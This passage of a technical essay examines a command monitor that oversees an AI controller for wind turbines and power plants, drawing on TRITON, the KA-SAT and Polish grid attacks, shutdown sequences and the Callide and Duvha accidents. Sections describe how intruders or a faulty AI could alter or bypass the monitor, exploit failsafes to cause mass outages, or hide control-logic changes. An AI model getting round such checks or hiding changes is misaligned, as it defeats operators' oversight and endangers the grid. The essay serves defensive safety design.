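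An intruder is harder to exclude than the AI, because the monitor needs maintenance and anyone with the access to maintain it can also change it. The TRITON intruders gained remote access to the computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The FBI recommends connecting such computers only to the safety network, isolating that network, and using one-way links to send other systems any data they need from it.

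This is easier at a refinery, which has staff on site, than at an unstaffed wind farm, where every rule change could mean a visit to every turbine. One compromise is to divide the rules between the turbine and the substation. Physical limits, such as maximum rotor speed, would stay locked inside the turbine, and technicians would change them only during scheduled service. Limits that depend on the grid would sit in a monitor at the substation, where two authorised people could change them remotely. An intruder who took over the remote connection could then reduce output or disrupt the grid, but couldn't raise the rotor speed limit.

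The AI's own connection needs the same attention. The US Department of Justice says that Russian hackers broke into the business network of Wolf Creek, the operator of a nuclear plant in Kansas. The computers on that network had no direct connection to control equipment. If the operator had run an AI agent there with authority to send commands to the plant, the agent could have given the intruders a connection.

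Intruders can also get in through software updates. In a separate campaign between 2012 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, hackers broke into suppliers of control systems and hid malware inside legitimate software updates. Checking that an update came from the supplier may not help if the supplier was itself compromised. Owners can try each update on a spare unit, then install it on one channel and wait before updating the other. They can also buy the AI controller and the monitor from different suppliers, so that one bad update can't change both.

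Refusing all updates isn't safe either. In June 2018, Schneider Electric fixed the weakness that TRITON had exploited, but almost four years later the FBI warned that older versions were still in use. A monitor with a few fixed rules needs fewer corrections than a larger program.

A physical key switch protects against remote changes because nobody can turn a key over a network. CISA notes that the TRITON malware needed the controller's switch in the "PROGRAM" position, so a switch that engineers leave there for convenience offers no protection. The ICS-CERT analysis quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018) adds that, once installed, the malware could change the controller whatever the position of the key. A monitor's key should therefore physically disconnect the circuit that can rewrite the program, instead of sending a signal that software may ignore.

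Keys also need managing. Schneider Electric, which sells an alternative, points out that anybody can turn a hard-wired bypass switch and that there is no record of who did. The FBI recommends auditing the keys and showing an alarm in the control room whenever a safety controller is in programming mode. At an unstaffed wind farm, that alarm has to reach someone who can find out whether a technician is on site.

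The fourth premise therefore holds only in part. Good separation can stop a faulty AI, or an intruder who has hijacked only the AI, from changing the monitor, but it isn't guaranteed to stop a patient intruder who reaches the maintenance computer while the key is in the wrong position. Owners who add a monitor should keep the hard-wired overspeed trip, because it has no program to rewrite.

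## What counts as a safe state for a turbine, a plant and the grid

A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which a given hazard is absent and stays absent. The definition has to name the hazard because no condition is safe against all of them. Once an overspeed trip has feathered a wind turbine's blades, the rotor can no longer run too fast, but a technician in the hub is still in danger because a feathered rotor can turn slowly until someone locks it. If the grid is short of power, the stopped turbine also makes the shortage worse.

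The fifth premise in the argument for a monitor is that the state it falls back on is safe and that the equipment can get there. Engineers distinguish three ways in which a component can respond to a failure:

- **Fail-safe:** it stops the equipment. An overspeed relay that needs power to keep its circuit closed will stop the turbine if that power fails.
- **Fail-operational:** it keeps working, perhaps in a reduced mode. A turbine that loses its link to the control centre can carry on under its local controls.
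- **Fail-silent:** it sends nothing, so that it can't send something wrong. A speed sensor that detects an internal fault stops transmitting.

One turbine can combine fail-silent, fail-operational and fail-safe parts. An AI controller should be fail-silent, because fallback control can take over if a timer detects that the commands have stopped. The turbine's local controls should usually be fail-operational, and its overspeed trip fail-safe.

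### What each machine needs after it stops

For most generating equipment, reaching a state safe from overspeed or overheating begins with cutting off the energy source. The machine still depends on other equipment working after that.

| Machine | Safe state | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | Blades feathered, generator disconnected | Backup power to finish turning the blades; a brake and a lock before anyone enters the hub |
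| Gas turbine | Fuel shut off, generator disconnected | Oil for the bearings; slow turning while the rotor cools |
| Steam plant | Fuel and steam shut off, generator disconnected | Oil and slow turning for the turbine; water and pressure relief for the boiler |
| Hydro unit | Water shut off, generator disconnected | Brakes once the rotor has slowed; another route for the river's water |
| Nuclear reactor | Control rods inserted, chain reaction stopped | Removal of heat from the fuel, for years |

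Large gas and steam turbines take many minutes to coast to a halt, and their bearings need oil throughout. If a hot rotor then stands still, its upper side stays warmer than its lower side and the shaft bends, so a motor keeps turning it slowly for hours or even days. In a hydro unit, closing the gates abruptly would stop a long column of moving water and could burst the pipe, so the gates close over several seconds. The rotor speeds up in the meantime and has to be strong enough to withstand the extra speed.

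A reactor needs the most care, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction has stopped. A common approximation for this decay heat is

P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × (t<sup>−0.2</sup> − (t + T)<sup>−0.2</sup>),

where P₀ is the reactor's thermal power before the stop, t the number of seconds since then, and T the number of seconds it had been running. For a reactor with 3,000 MW of thermal power that has run for a year, the formula gives about 180 MW after one second, 30 MW after an hour and 13 MW after a day. Even 13 MW can boil away about 21 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and the fuel in three of them melted.

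A command monitor therefore has to keep enforcing the rules for pumps, fans and valves after the main machine has stopped, because some commands can still harm it. Switching off the oil pump is harmless when a steam turbine is cold but destructive while it is coasting down.

### Why the grid has no safe way to stop

A grid is in a safe state when generation matches consumption and its frequency, voltages and line loads are within limits. If a generator stops, the machines still connected briefly make up the difference with some of their rotational energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

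Cutting the power altogether would remove the hazard to the power lines but create new ones for hospitals, railways and homes in winter. It would also make other safe states harder to maintain, since the pumps that cool a stopped reactor normally run on grid power and would have to switch to diesel generators. The grid therefore has to be fail-operational, and in its reduced mode it disconnects some customers so that the rest keep their supply. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022), a draft from the association of European transmission operators, sets out the order of these steps for continental Europe. Below 49.8 Hz, pumped-storage plants stop pumping and customers who have agreed to interruptions lose power. Automatic disconnection of other customers starts below 49 Hz.

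The grid easily replaces the output of one 5 MW turbine when it stops, but a rule that stops thousands of turbines at the same moment endangers the grid.

### The satellite attack of February 2022

On 24 February 2022, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, an attack cut off tens of thousands of modems from KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides internet access across Europe. Viasat, which owns the network, reported in *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that the intruders used the network's own management functions to overwrite data in many modems at once. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

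The German turbine maker Enercon used the network to supervise wind turbines. The satellite outage stopped only the remote monitoring and control of these turbines, although the headline of Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) suggests that the turbines themselves stopped. In a statement that evwind reproduced, Enercon said that the outage affected 5,800 turbines with a total capacity of 11 GW, and that they kept running in automatic mode and regulated themselves.

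In this reduced mode, Enercon could no longer reset a turbine remotely after a fault, so a service team had to visit it. But the grid operators still had their own access and could reduce the turbines' output if necessary. For this reason, Germany's cybersecurity office expected no effect on grid stability, Power Technology reported.

The repair took weeks. By 22 March, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms, about 26 a day, and still had no communication with 618, according to its press release in Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, it had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines, as evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption* reports. If the turbines had stopped when they lost the link and waited for a technician, many might have stood idle for a month.

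### If all the turbines had stopped at once

Suppose that the 11 GW of turbines were running at 30% of capacity and that each had a rule to stop when it lost its link. If all of them stopped together, the grid would lose

0.30 × 11 GW = 3.3 GW.

Continental Europe plans its fast reserves around a reference incident, a sudden loss of 3 GW. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), published by the Italian energy regulator ARERA, confirms this figure. Since December 2025, grid operators have calculated the reserve from probabilities instead, as the version history of ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019) shows. The new calculation starts at 3 GW and can only go up, in steps of 100 MW.

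The assumed loss is thus 10% larger than the reference incident. The margin is within the uncertainty of the figures, since Enercon later gave the capacity as "more than 10 gigawatts", and 30% of 10 GW is exactly 3 GW. The 30% is an assumption too, and the result changes a great deal with the wind:

| Output of the turbines | Power lost | Multiple of the reference incident | Share of a 200 GW load | Share of a 405 GW load |
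|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 GW | 0.4 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 3.3 GW | 1.1 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 6.6 GW | 2.2 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 11 GW | 3.7 | 5.5% | 2.7% |

The two loads come from ENTSO-E's scenarios for 2022. Consumption was 200 GW at its lowest and 405 GW on a day with a lot of wind and sun. These turbines would be more likely to run at full output on the windy day, so the last figure in the table is more realistic than the 5.5% beside it.

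Exceeding the reference incident doesn't by itself cause a blackout. The initial rate at which the frequency falls is approximately

df/dt = (ΔP / P<sub>load</sub>) × (50 / T<sub>A</sub>),

where ΔP is the lost power, P<sub>load</sub> the total consumption, and T<sub>A</sub> a time constant that is larger when more heavy machines are spinning. ENTSO-E's value for the hour of lowest load is 7 seconds, so a loss of 3.3 GW gives 0.12 Hz per second. Without any response, the frequency would drop from 50 to 49.8 Hz in 1.7 seconds.

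The fast reserves would respond, and they deliver their full 3 GW at 49.8 Hz, which amounts to 15 GW for each hertz of deviation. Consumption also falls by about 2% per hertz, or 4 GW. The frequency would therefore settle about

3.3 / (15 + 4) = 0.17 Hz

below normal, at 49.83 Hz. It would probably dip lower first, because the reserves need time to act. Below 49.8 Hz some older generators, with a combined capacity of about 2 GW, start to disconnect, and a further 11.5 GW have their threshold at 49.5 Hz. Interruptible customers and pumps would disconnect too, which helps. In ENTSO-E's simulations, the existing measures coped with losses of up to 5% of total load, which is 10 GW even in the hour of lowest consumption.

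So a loss of 3.3 GW alone would probably not have blacked out Europe. But the simulations treat the continent as a single point and calculate only the balance of power. They leave out overloaded lines and abnormal voltages, and they assume the grid stays in one piece. The grid is also losing inertia, its natural resistance to sudden changes, because solar panels and modern wind turbines connect through electronics and add little of it. ENTSO-E expects T<sub>A</sub> on a windy, sunny day to fall from 4.9 seconds in 2022 to 3.1 in 2030. Even with the higher consumption expected by then, the same loss would make the frequency fall about 40% faster.

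The real attack would also have cut generation more slowly than in the thought experiment. Viasat saw modems across Europe go offline over about 45 minutes. If each turbine had stopped when its modem failed, and the failures had been evenly spread over that time, the grid would have lost about 73 MW a minute. Slower reserves, which people activate by hand within 15 minutes, could probably have replaced power at that rate.

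### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

The attack in Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, went further into the equipment than the KA-SAT attack. CERT Polska found that the intruders had damaged the remote terminal units (RTUs) at the substations where at least 30 wind and solar farms connect to the grid. Some RTUs restarted endlessly, and others lost all their files. In some cases the intruders also disabled the local operator's display. In two cases they damaged protection and control relays, which shut down and couldn't restart.

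The farms kept generating because the damaged RTUs only passed on commands and readings. According to SecurityWeek, most industrial devices continue in their last known state when they lose communication. This worked as a fail-operational design for the equipment. Losing a relay is worse than losing an RTU, because a failed relay can't disconnect a line when a fault occurs, and the farm may appear to be running normally with less protection than before.

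The regional grid operators in Poland lost remote control of the farms, whereas operators in the Enercon case could still reduce the turbines' output. If a nearby line had become overloaded, the Polish operators would have needed another way to lower the farms' output, such as sending a crew.

Polish officials and outside experts disagreed about how serious the danger was. The national grid operator, Polskie Sieci Elektroenergetyczne, concluded that the attack did not affect the stability of the power system. CERT Polska says the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation, but that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the system at the time. The Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying the transmission networks were never threatened. But his digital affairs minister said the incident came "very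 close to a blackout", according to Antoniuk's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*.

The security company Dragos, which helped to investigate one of the victims, took a middle position. It warned in Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites* that suddenly losing all the affected generation could have caused failures elsewhere, though any outages would probably have been local. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* reports Dragos's estimate that the affected capacity was about 1.2 GW, or 5% of Poland's output.

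The grid operator's assessment seems the most convincing. Poland belongs to the continental grid, and even if every site was at full output, 1.2 GW is 40% of the reference incident. However, the farms may have kept running partly because of what the intruders chose to do. Dragos says the sites kept too few logs to establish whether the intruders also tried to send operating commands. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how another attack in the same campaign shut down the steam turbine at a smaller heat and power plant.

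### Two tests of "when in doubt, stop"

"When in doubt, stop" is good advice for a single machine. Two blackouts show what can happen when many generators follow it together.

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Great Britain. The line's protection cleared the fault in under 0.1 seconds, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas power station unexpectedly cut their output. Many small generators also disconnected. A generator cut off from the main grid could keep a line live while a repair crew believes it is dead, so these generators have protection to detect the separation. A sudden shift in the voltage wave or a rapid change in frequency can indicate separation, but both also occur in a large disturbance.

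National Grid ESO (2020), the system operator at the time, was holding 1,000 MW of automatic backup. Its interim and final reports together give this sequence:

| Loss | Size (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators, after the shift in voltage | 150 | 150 |
| Hornsea wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford | 244 | 1,131 |
| Small generators, after the rapid fall in frequency | 350 | 1,481 |
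| Two gas turbines at Little Barford | 397 | 1,878 |

Hornsea and the steam turbine together lost 981 MW, which the backup could just have covered. The 150 MW lost from small generators took the total past 1,000 MW, and the falling frequency then disconnected another 350 MW. Judging by National Grid ESO's description, these small generators were healthy. Their protection used up the backup's margin early, but it didn't cause the blackout alone, because the two large plants eventually lost 1,378 MW between them.

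A similar effect weakened the last defence, the automatic disconnection of demand. When the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, local networks disconnected 892 MW of demand, but this relieved the grid by only 350 MW because about 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time. Some of these generators may have been on the networks that lost power. *The role of distributed generation in the UK blackout*, published by Net Zero Watch, a group that campaigns against net-zero policy, takes these figures from the energy regulator, Ofgem. Ofgem's *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage* found that the outage affected more than one million consumers.

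The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was far worse, and it began with a voltage problem. At 12:32:57, generators with an output of 355 MW disconnected near Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected nineteen seconds later, and 928 MW a second after that, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Some of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down. Without them the voltage rose, and overvoltage protection disconnected more generators.

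The three losses add up to about 2 GW, less than the reference incident. Digital Substation reports that both countries still lost their entire load, about 31.5 GW, and that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Automatically disconnecting customers couldn't stop the collapse, because it corrects a shortage of power and the problem was too much voltage. It also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

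The panel found no single cause. Voltage control was poor, and Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV lines, which left little room before generators disconnected. Many protection settings also differed from the requirements or didn't suit the system. Disconnecting above a certain voltage is reasonable, since overvoltage can destroy equipment, but a generator that disconnects earlier than necessary leaves neighbouring generators to deal with the overvoltage.

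Some generators changed their output so quickly after a new setpoint that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. An AI controller could have the same effect with an ordinary command that stops no turbine and breaks no turbine's limits. The monitor at a wind farm's substation should therefore limit how fast the farm's total output changes, to a rate agreed with the grid operator.

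Both blackouts suggest that a machine should stop at once when it measures danger to itself. When many machines share a disturbance or lose the same signal, they should usually keep running, or stop at different times if they have to stop. ENTSO-E's defence plan calls for staggered disconnection when the frequency is too high, but older generators don't always do this. An ENTSO-E survey found that about 55 GW of capacity would disconnect at the same frequency, 51.0 Hz.

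Wind turbines can easily stagger their shutdowns. Each could have its own fixed delay, set at installation, which would work even if the network failed. If the 5,800 Enercon turbines stopped over 30 minutes, about three would stop every second and the grid would lose 110 MW a minute. After 15 minutes, when the slower reserves have to be fully available, the grid would have lost only 1.65 GW.

### Could an intruder use the failsafe to cause an outage?

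If the failsafe stops many machines in response to something easy to cause, an intruder could use it to shut them down. Under a rule to stop when communication is lost, the KA-SAT attackers would have shut down thousands of turbines without breaking into any of them, and the damaged RTUs in Poland would have stopped 30 farms.

A command monitor could create the same weakness. Suppose an intruder takes over an AI controller that serves 40 wind farms and makes it send absurd commands, such as 50 MW for a 5 MW turbine. Every monitor correctly rejects them and, after a few rejections, disconnects the AI as unreliable. If the monitors then stop the turbines, the intruder has caused an outage without getting any destructive commands through. If they instead switch the turbines to fallback control that keeps to the grid operator's limits, the attack has very little effect.

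The best response therefore depends on whether one action by an intruder could set off the failsafe at many sites:

| Trigger | Could one action affect many sites? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link to the control centre | Yes, through a shared network | Keep running under local control, within the last grid limit |
| AI controller silent or repeatedly refused | Yes, if the sites share an AI | Switch to fallback control |
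| Monitor fails its self-check | Yes, through a shared update | Switch to fallback control; staggered stop if the protection is also in doubt |
| Remote order to stop | Yes, through a shared login | Carry it out for one site; require a second approval for a whole fleet |
| Overspeed on a hard-wired sensor | Hardly, without visiting each turbine | Stop immediately |

Continuing to run after the control link fails is also risky, because an intruder could send a harmful setpoint and then cut the link. Equipment that holds its last known state would keep running at that setpoint. When the link fails, the turbine should therefore return to a setpoint that its local controls have checked against present conditions. A grid limit that arrived just before the failure is harder to judge, because it may be genuine. Grid limits need authentication as much as stop orders do, since an intruder could also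 stop the farm by forging a limit of zero.

A rule that delays or restricts simultaneous stops must never apply to a trip based on measured danger. In a storm, hundreds of turbines may have to stop within minutes because the wind is too strong for them. The grid operator can use a weather forecast to prepare for that loss of generation, but has no such warning of an attack.

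## How an orderly shutdown runs, step by step

An orderly shutdown unloads, disconnects, slows and cools a machine in a fixed order. A generator's shaft speeds up if it loses its load while still being driven, so the shutdown has to remove the driving power before it disconnects the load. A wind turbine shuts down in about a minute, but a large steam turbine may need days to cool. In an emergency there isn't time for every step, and a faster stop strains the machine more.

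### Four ways to stop a wind turbine

Most turbines have something like these four stops, though manufacturers use different names for them. The times are for the blades to turn 90°, at an assumed 2° per second in a normal stop and 8° per second in the others.

| Stop | Trigger | Time to feather the blades | Mechanical load | Equipment it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | An operator, a controller or too little wind | 45 seconds | Low | Turbine controller, pitch drives, generator and grid connection |
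| Fast stop | The turbine controller detects a fault, such as a lost grid connection | 11 seconds | High | Turbine controller and pitch drives, with stored energy if the grid has failed |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | 11 seconds | High, and highest if the brake acts at the same time | Hard-wired circuit, stored energy, sometimes the brake |
| Trip | A protection device measures danger, such as overspeed | 11 seconds | As in an emergency stop | Protection sensors, hard-wired circuit, stored energy |

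An AI controller needs only the normal stop. If it requests an emergency stop, the command monitor can order a normal one instead, because the turbine's own protection will act faster if there is real danger.

### A normal stop, from full power to parked

Suppose the 5 MW reference turbine from the overspeed example is running at full output, with its rotor turning at 12.1 revolutions per minute.

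1. The turbine controller lowers the power setpoint and starts to pitch the blades, so the torque from the wind and the opposing torque from the generator fall together.
2. The blades continue towards 90° while the generator holds the rotor back. With no torque from the wind, full generator torque would slow the rotor by 0.91 revolutions per minute every second and stop it in about 13 seconds. A normal stop uses less torque and takes longer.
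3. The controller disconnects the generator once the measured power is close to zero.
4. The brake stops the rotor if someone needs it to stand still.
5. The turbine parks with its blades feathered, and a technician locks the rotor before entering the hub.

The brake comes late because the rotor holds too much energy at full speed. With the inertia J and speed ω given earlier, this energy is

½Jω² = 35 million joules.

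At full output, the wind adds another 5.3 million joules every second. If the brake acted alone, with the blades still at their power-producing angle, the wind would replace all the stored energy in under seven seconds. The brake could overheat before it stopped the rotor.

Disconnecting the generator first would be worse, because the blades would have to start moving within 1.9 seconds. Hansen (2015) says in *Aerodynamics of Wind Turbines* that losing the generator can lead to a very dangerous breakdown.

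### What a fast stop does to the tower

At full output, the wind pushes on the reference turbine's rotor with a force of about 800 kilonewtons. The hub is 90 metres above the ground, so this force bends the tower with a moment of about 72 meganewton-metres (MNm) at its base. When a stop removes the force, the tower springs back and swings past upright.

The size of the swing depends on how fast the force disappears. If it falls steadily to zero over τ seconds, the tower swings to either side of upright by a fraction of its original deflection equal to

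A = |sin(πτ/T)| / (πτ/T),

where T is the time the tower takes for one natural swing, about 3.1 seconds here. Suppose, as in the overspeed example, that 12° of blade movement is enough to remove the force. This takes 1.5 seconds in a fast stop and 6 seconds in a normal one.

| Stop | Time to remove the force | Swing past upright | Moment on the backswing | Total change in moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
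| Fast | 1.5 seconds | 66% | 47 MNm | 119 MNm |
| Normal | 6 seconds | 3% to 16% | 2 to 12 MNm | 74 to 84 MNm |

The formula gives 3% for the normal stop, but a slightly different tower could swing by up to 16%. Fatigue damage in welded steel grows roughly with the fourth power of the change in load, so one fast stop wears the tower about as much as four to seven normal ones. This is probably an underestimate, because it counts only the first swing and ignores the upwind push from feathered blades on a rotor that is still turning fast.

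*Structural response of a commercial wind turbine to various stopping events* (Bas, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports strain measurements taken at several heights on the tower of a working 2.3 MW turbine during its three most common kinds of stop. Each kind produced a recognisable strain pattern in the tower as the stop began, while the rotor slowed, and after the stop had finished.

Designers have long treated normal shutdowns and emergency stops separately. *Wind energy generation systems* (IEC, 2025), or IEC 61400-1, is the main international design standard for wind turbines, and its contents list shows separate load calculations for each. An older edition, published in Slovenia as SIST (2004), required designers to count normal shutdowns towards fatigue but to check emergency shutdowns only against the turbine's ultimate strength. A turbine that met this edition should survive an emergency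 stop, but its designers didn't have to calculate the fatigue damage from a few hundred of them.

### The safety chain

The hard-wired overspeed trip is usually part of a longer circuit called the safety chain. Current flows through a series of closed contacts, including one each for overspeed, excessive vibration, twisted cables and the emergency buttons. If any contact opens, the current stops, and relays disconnect the generator and make the pitch drives feather the blades. The chain is fail-safe against a broken wire or a failed power supply because either one also stops the current.

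The turbine controller can open the safety chain but can't hold it closed. After a trip, the chain stays open until someone resets it, ideally after finding the cause. A command monitor probably shouldn't have its own contact in the chain, because an intruder could then stop the turbine by crashing the monitor. If the monitor fails, fallback control can take over.

IEC 61400-1 requires protection to act when the controls fail to keep the turbine within its limits, such as those on speed or vibration. Protection takes priority over control, and a single fault in its power source must not disable it. Earlier editions treated control and protection essentially as separate systems. According to Windtech International, the current edition also allows a safety-oriented programmed controller that does both. This saves wiring and allows more complex protection, but it also puts protection back into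 software, which strengthens the case for keeping a hard-wired overspeed trip.

Opening the safety chain doesn't help if the blades can't move. In many turbines, each blade has its own drive and its own energy store, such as a battery, a capacitor or a tank of pressurised hydraulic fluid. A drive that used 20 kW for 11 seconds would need only 220,000 joules, about as much as a laptop battery holds. Delivering that energy within seconds is harder, especially in freezing weather from a battery that may have sat unused for years.

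Separate stores also make the three blades partly independent. If one blade sticks, the other two can usually slow the rotor, though the uneven forces put a heavy load on the hub and tower.

### Shutting down a steam or gas unit

A steam unit follows the same principle with more equipment:

1. The operators reduce the load in stages, and fuel, air and feedwater fall with it.
2. The control system shuts the steam valves and cuts off the boiler's fuel.
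3. Instruments confirm that the turbine has stopped producing power.
4. The generator breaker opens, followed by the field breaker, which switches off the generator's magnet. Pumps and fans that drew power from the generator switch to a standby supply.
5. The shaft coasts down over many minutes while pumps supply its bearings with oil.
6. A motor turns the shaft slowly until the rotor has cooled evenly.

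Engineers call this order sequential tripping. Step 3 works because a generator can also run as a motor. Once the steam stops, the grid keeps the shaft turning and power flows into the machine. A reverse-power relay detects this and opens the breaker. According to SEL, this reverse flow confirms that every source of mechanical power is gone, including steam leaking through a valve that hasn't closed properly.

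A small steam leak through the valves can be dangerous. Suppose full steam torque would take a shaft from rest to full speed in 8 seconds. If the breaker opened at full load and the valves stayed open, the speed would rise by 12.5% of normal every second and reach 110% in 0.8 seconds. With a leak of 2% of full power, the speed would rise 50 times more slowly and reach 110% after about 40 seconds, or somewhat later because of friction. Operators can easily miss this slow rise when the valves appear to be shut from the control room.

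The breaker has to open after the generator has stopped producing power but before the turbine blades get too hot. In *Sequential tripping of steam turbine generators*, Waudby, Kerrigan and colleagues (1999) warn against opening it immediately after a boiler or turbine trip. But waiting too long also does damage. According to ABB's *REC650 Applications Manual*, steam turbines easily overheat when the steam flow stops, because the steam normally carries heat away from the blades.

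Many gas turbines shut down in a slightly different order. The breaker opens when output is close to zero, but a small flame keeps burning for several minutes so that the hot parts cool gradually. This is reasonable because the fuel valve responds quickly and the governor still regulates the shaft's speed.

An electrical fault inside the generator requires a different response, because every second connected to the grid does more damage. The IEEE Power System Relaying Committee's *IEEE Tutorial on the Protection of Synchronous Generators* (2011) recommends shutting the valves and opening both breakers at the same time. It also describes two modes that leave the turbine running. One opens both breakers, for problems operators may be able to correct quickly. The other opens only the generator breaker, so the unit can keep supplying its own pumps and fans during a grid disturbance. A command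 such as "stop unit 4" is therefore incomplete until it specifies the kind of stop, and during a fault the plant's protection should make that choice.

### When the confirmation fails

A reverse-power relay must detect the power that drives the turbine as a motor, which for a large steam turbine can be a tiny fraction of its rating. In a normal shutdown, the operators have already brought real and reactive power close to zero, so the relay can measure it clearly. SEL warns that if the steam stops unexpectedly, the reactive power may stay high, and a relay that has worked in many normal shutdowns may not operate.

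Suppose the machine draws 1% of its rating as real power and exchanges 30% as reactive power. The current is then within 2° of the angle it would have if no real power flowed, so a 2° error in the relay's measurement could hide the reversal completely. Years of successful shutdowns would not have tested this case.

The sequence can also get stuck if the high-voltage breaker is already open and the generator is supplying only its own pumps and fans. No power can then flow back from the grid, so the relay never receives the signal it needs. The IEEE Power System Relaying Committee suggests using low frequency as another trigger, since the shaft slows once the steam is gone. It also recommends a separate reverse-power relay as a backup in case a valve switch or the main relay fails.

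Plant staff can check for leaking steam after every shutdown. *How Effective Is Your Steam Turbine Sequential Tripping Protection?*, a note from the American insurer AEGIS, recommends plotting the shaft speed every second from one minute before the breaker opens until one minute after. No reading should be higher than the previous one. If the speed rises even briefly, engineers should find out why before they restart the unit. A program could easily compare the readings, and a monitor could block a restart if the speed had risen.

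### Callide C4: no power to stop

The bearings of a large turbine support the shaft on a thin film of oil. Without this film, metal rubs on metal, and the heat can destroy the bearings within minutes. Plants therefore have several oil pumps, including an emergency pump that runs on a battery.

On 25 May 2021, unit C4 at the coal-fired Callide power station in Queensland lost both its alternating-current and its battery-backed direct-current (DC) supplies while staff were bringing a new battery charger into service. The steam stopped, but the breaker stayed closed, and the grid drove the generator as a motor. The oil pumps had no power, and neither did the control and protection equipment that should have disconnected the generator.

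Sean Brady, the forensic engineer who led the independent investigation, found that four technical faults combined over 34 minutes, according to the engineering magazine Create. The turbine and generator broke apart, and a 300 kg piece of metal ended up in the roof. Nobody died, but the unit didn't return to service until August 2024.

A wind turbine's safety chain stops the turbine when it loses current, whereas a large breaker like the one at Callide usually needs current from a battery to open and stays closed without it. This design prevents a brief dip in the supply from disconnecting a healthy power station, but it makes the battery part of the protection system. At Callide, the same failure prevented the breaker from disconnecting the generator and cut off the oil the generator needed while it remained connected.

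A command monitor wouldn't have helped, because the damage did not come from a bad command. If the monitor had run on the same supply, it would have failed too.

CS Energy's *Callide Unit C4 recovery* says the company has since improved the generator protection and DC supplies at the station, and the DC supplies at another plant, Kogan Creek. The company has also changed its procedures for electrical access and risk assessment. Brady criticised the company as well as the equipment, and Create quotes his finding that CS Energy "did not value or practise effective process safety".

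### Duvha Unit 4: destroyed by a safety test

The overspeed accident at the Duvha coal-fired power station in South Africa happened during a test of a turbine's overspeed protection. South African law required Eskom, the state-owned electricity company, to run this test on each turbine once a year. Fin24's *Eskom reports 600MW electricity shortage* (2011) describes the method. The operators disconnect the unit from the grid, then gradually admit more steam until the shaft exceeds its normal 3,000 revolutions per minute by more than 10%. At that point a mechanical bolt should trigger the protection.

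On 9 February 2011, the bolt mechanism on Unit 4 failed to operate. The electronic governor also failed to limit the speed, according to a summary of a parliamentary briefing published by People's Assembly, a South African monitoring site. An earlier modification let the turbine accelerate so fast that the operators had only seconds to press the emergency buttons after it passed 3,500 rpm. The turbine broke apart at about 4,100 rpm.

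The forces that pull a rotor apart grow with the square of its speed. They were 21% above normal at 3,300 revolutions per minute, where the bolt should have acted, and 87% above normal at 4,100. Blades, couplings and bearing supports flew out of the machine and a fire started, but nobody was hurt. *Steam Turbine Failure During Overspeed Test* (2011), a presentation from the industrial fire-safety organisation JOIFF, shows a shaft thrown from the unit and damage to the roof 20 metres above the turbine.

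Eskom published the findings that November, in a statement reproduced in Politicsweb's *Eskom's profits at R12.8bn so far*. The investigators, who included independent experts appointed by the insurers, found that the root cause was a modification the station had made to the governor in 2004. The direct cause was an operator's failure to follow the test procedure. Fin24 reports that the various investigators also found deficient management in several areas.

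The operator's mistake probably deserves the least weight, because two automatic devices should have caught it and both failed. The IEEE Power System Relaying Committee says that operating procedures can't replace automatic protection for generators, because most events happen too fast for a person to respond.

The modification is the part of this accident most relevant to AI controllers. It changed how the governor behaved in a rare situation, and the unit ran for about seven years before the change contributed to the accident. If the station ran the required yearly tests, the modified governor went through several of them without destroying the turbine. A change an AI controller made to control logic could stay hidden just as long. Eskom later replaced the modification with one approved by the manufacturer, and did the same on other units at Duvha where necessary.

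### Wear from repeated stops

An intruder could also damage turbines by misusing the emergency stop. Jason Staggs, who has studied the security of working wind farms, told North American Clean Energy that this could cause excessive wear on critical parts such as the gearbox (*Wind Farms are Not Ready for Ransomware*). *Wind farm security* (Staggs, Ferlemann and Shenoi, 2017) examines the wider threats to wind farms and ways to reduce them.

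Staggs does not say how many stops would make a gearbox fail, but the effect is plausible because an emergency stop reverses large forces in the drivetrain as well as in the tower. A faulty AI controller could cause the same damage without an intruder by stopping and restarting a turbine whenever a reading crossed a threshold.

Ordinary weather already causes repeated stops. *Variation of Loads on Offshore Wind Turbine Drivetrains During Measured Shutdown Events* reports that turbines at an offshore wind farm shut down several times in strong winds, as the wind speed varied around the limit above which they must stop. Setting the restart threshold below that limit reduces repeated stops, just as a gap between thresholds reduces repeated switching between an AI and fallback control.

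Limiting restarts is safer than limiting stops, because a monitor that refuses stops above a set number might refuse one that the turbine needs. A restart limit also limits repeated stops, since a turbine has to restart before anyone can stop it again. For example, after two emergency stops in an hour, the monitor could keep the turbine parked until a person had reviewed them. An intruder could still use this rule to keep the turbine out of service, but the lost output would cost less than a broken gearbox.

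### Designing a shutdown that works when other things fail

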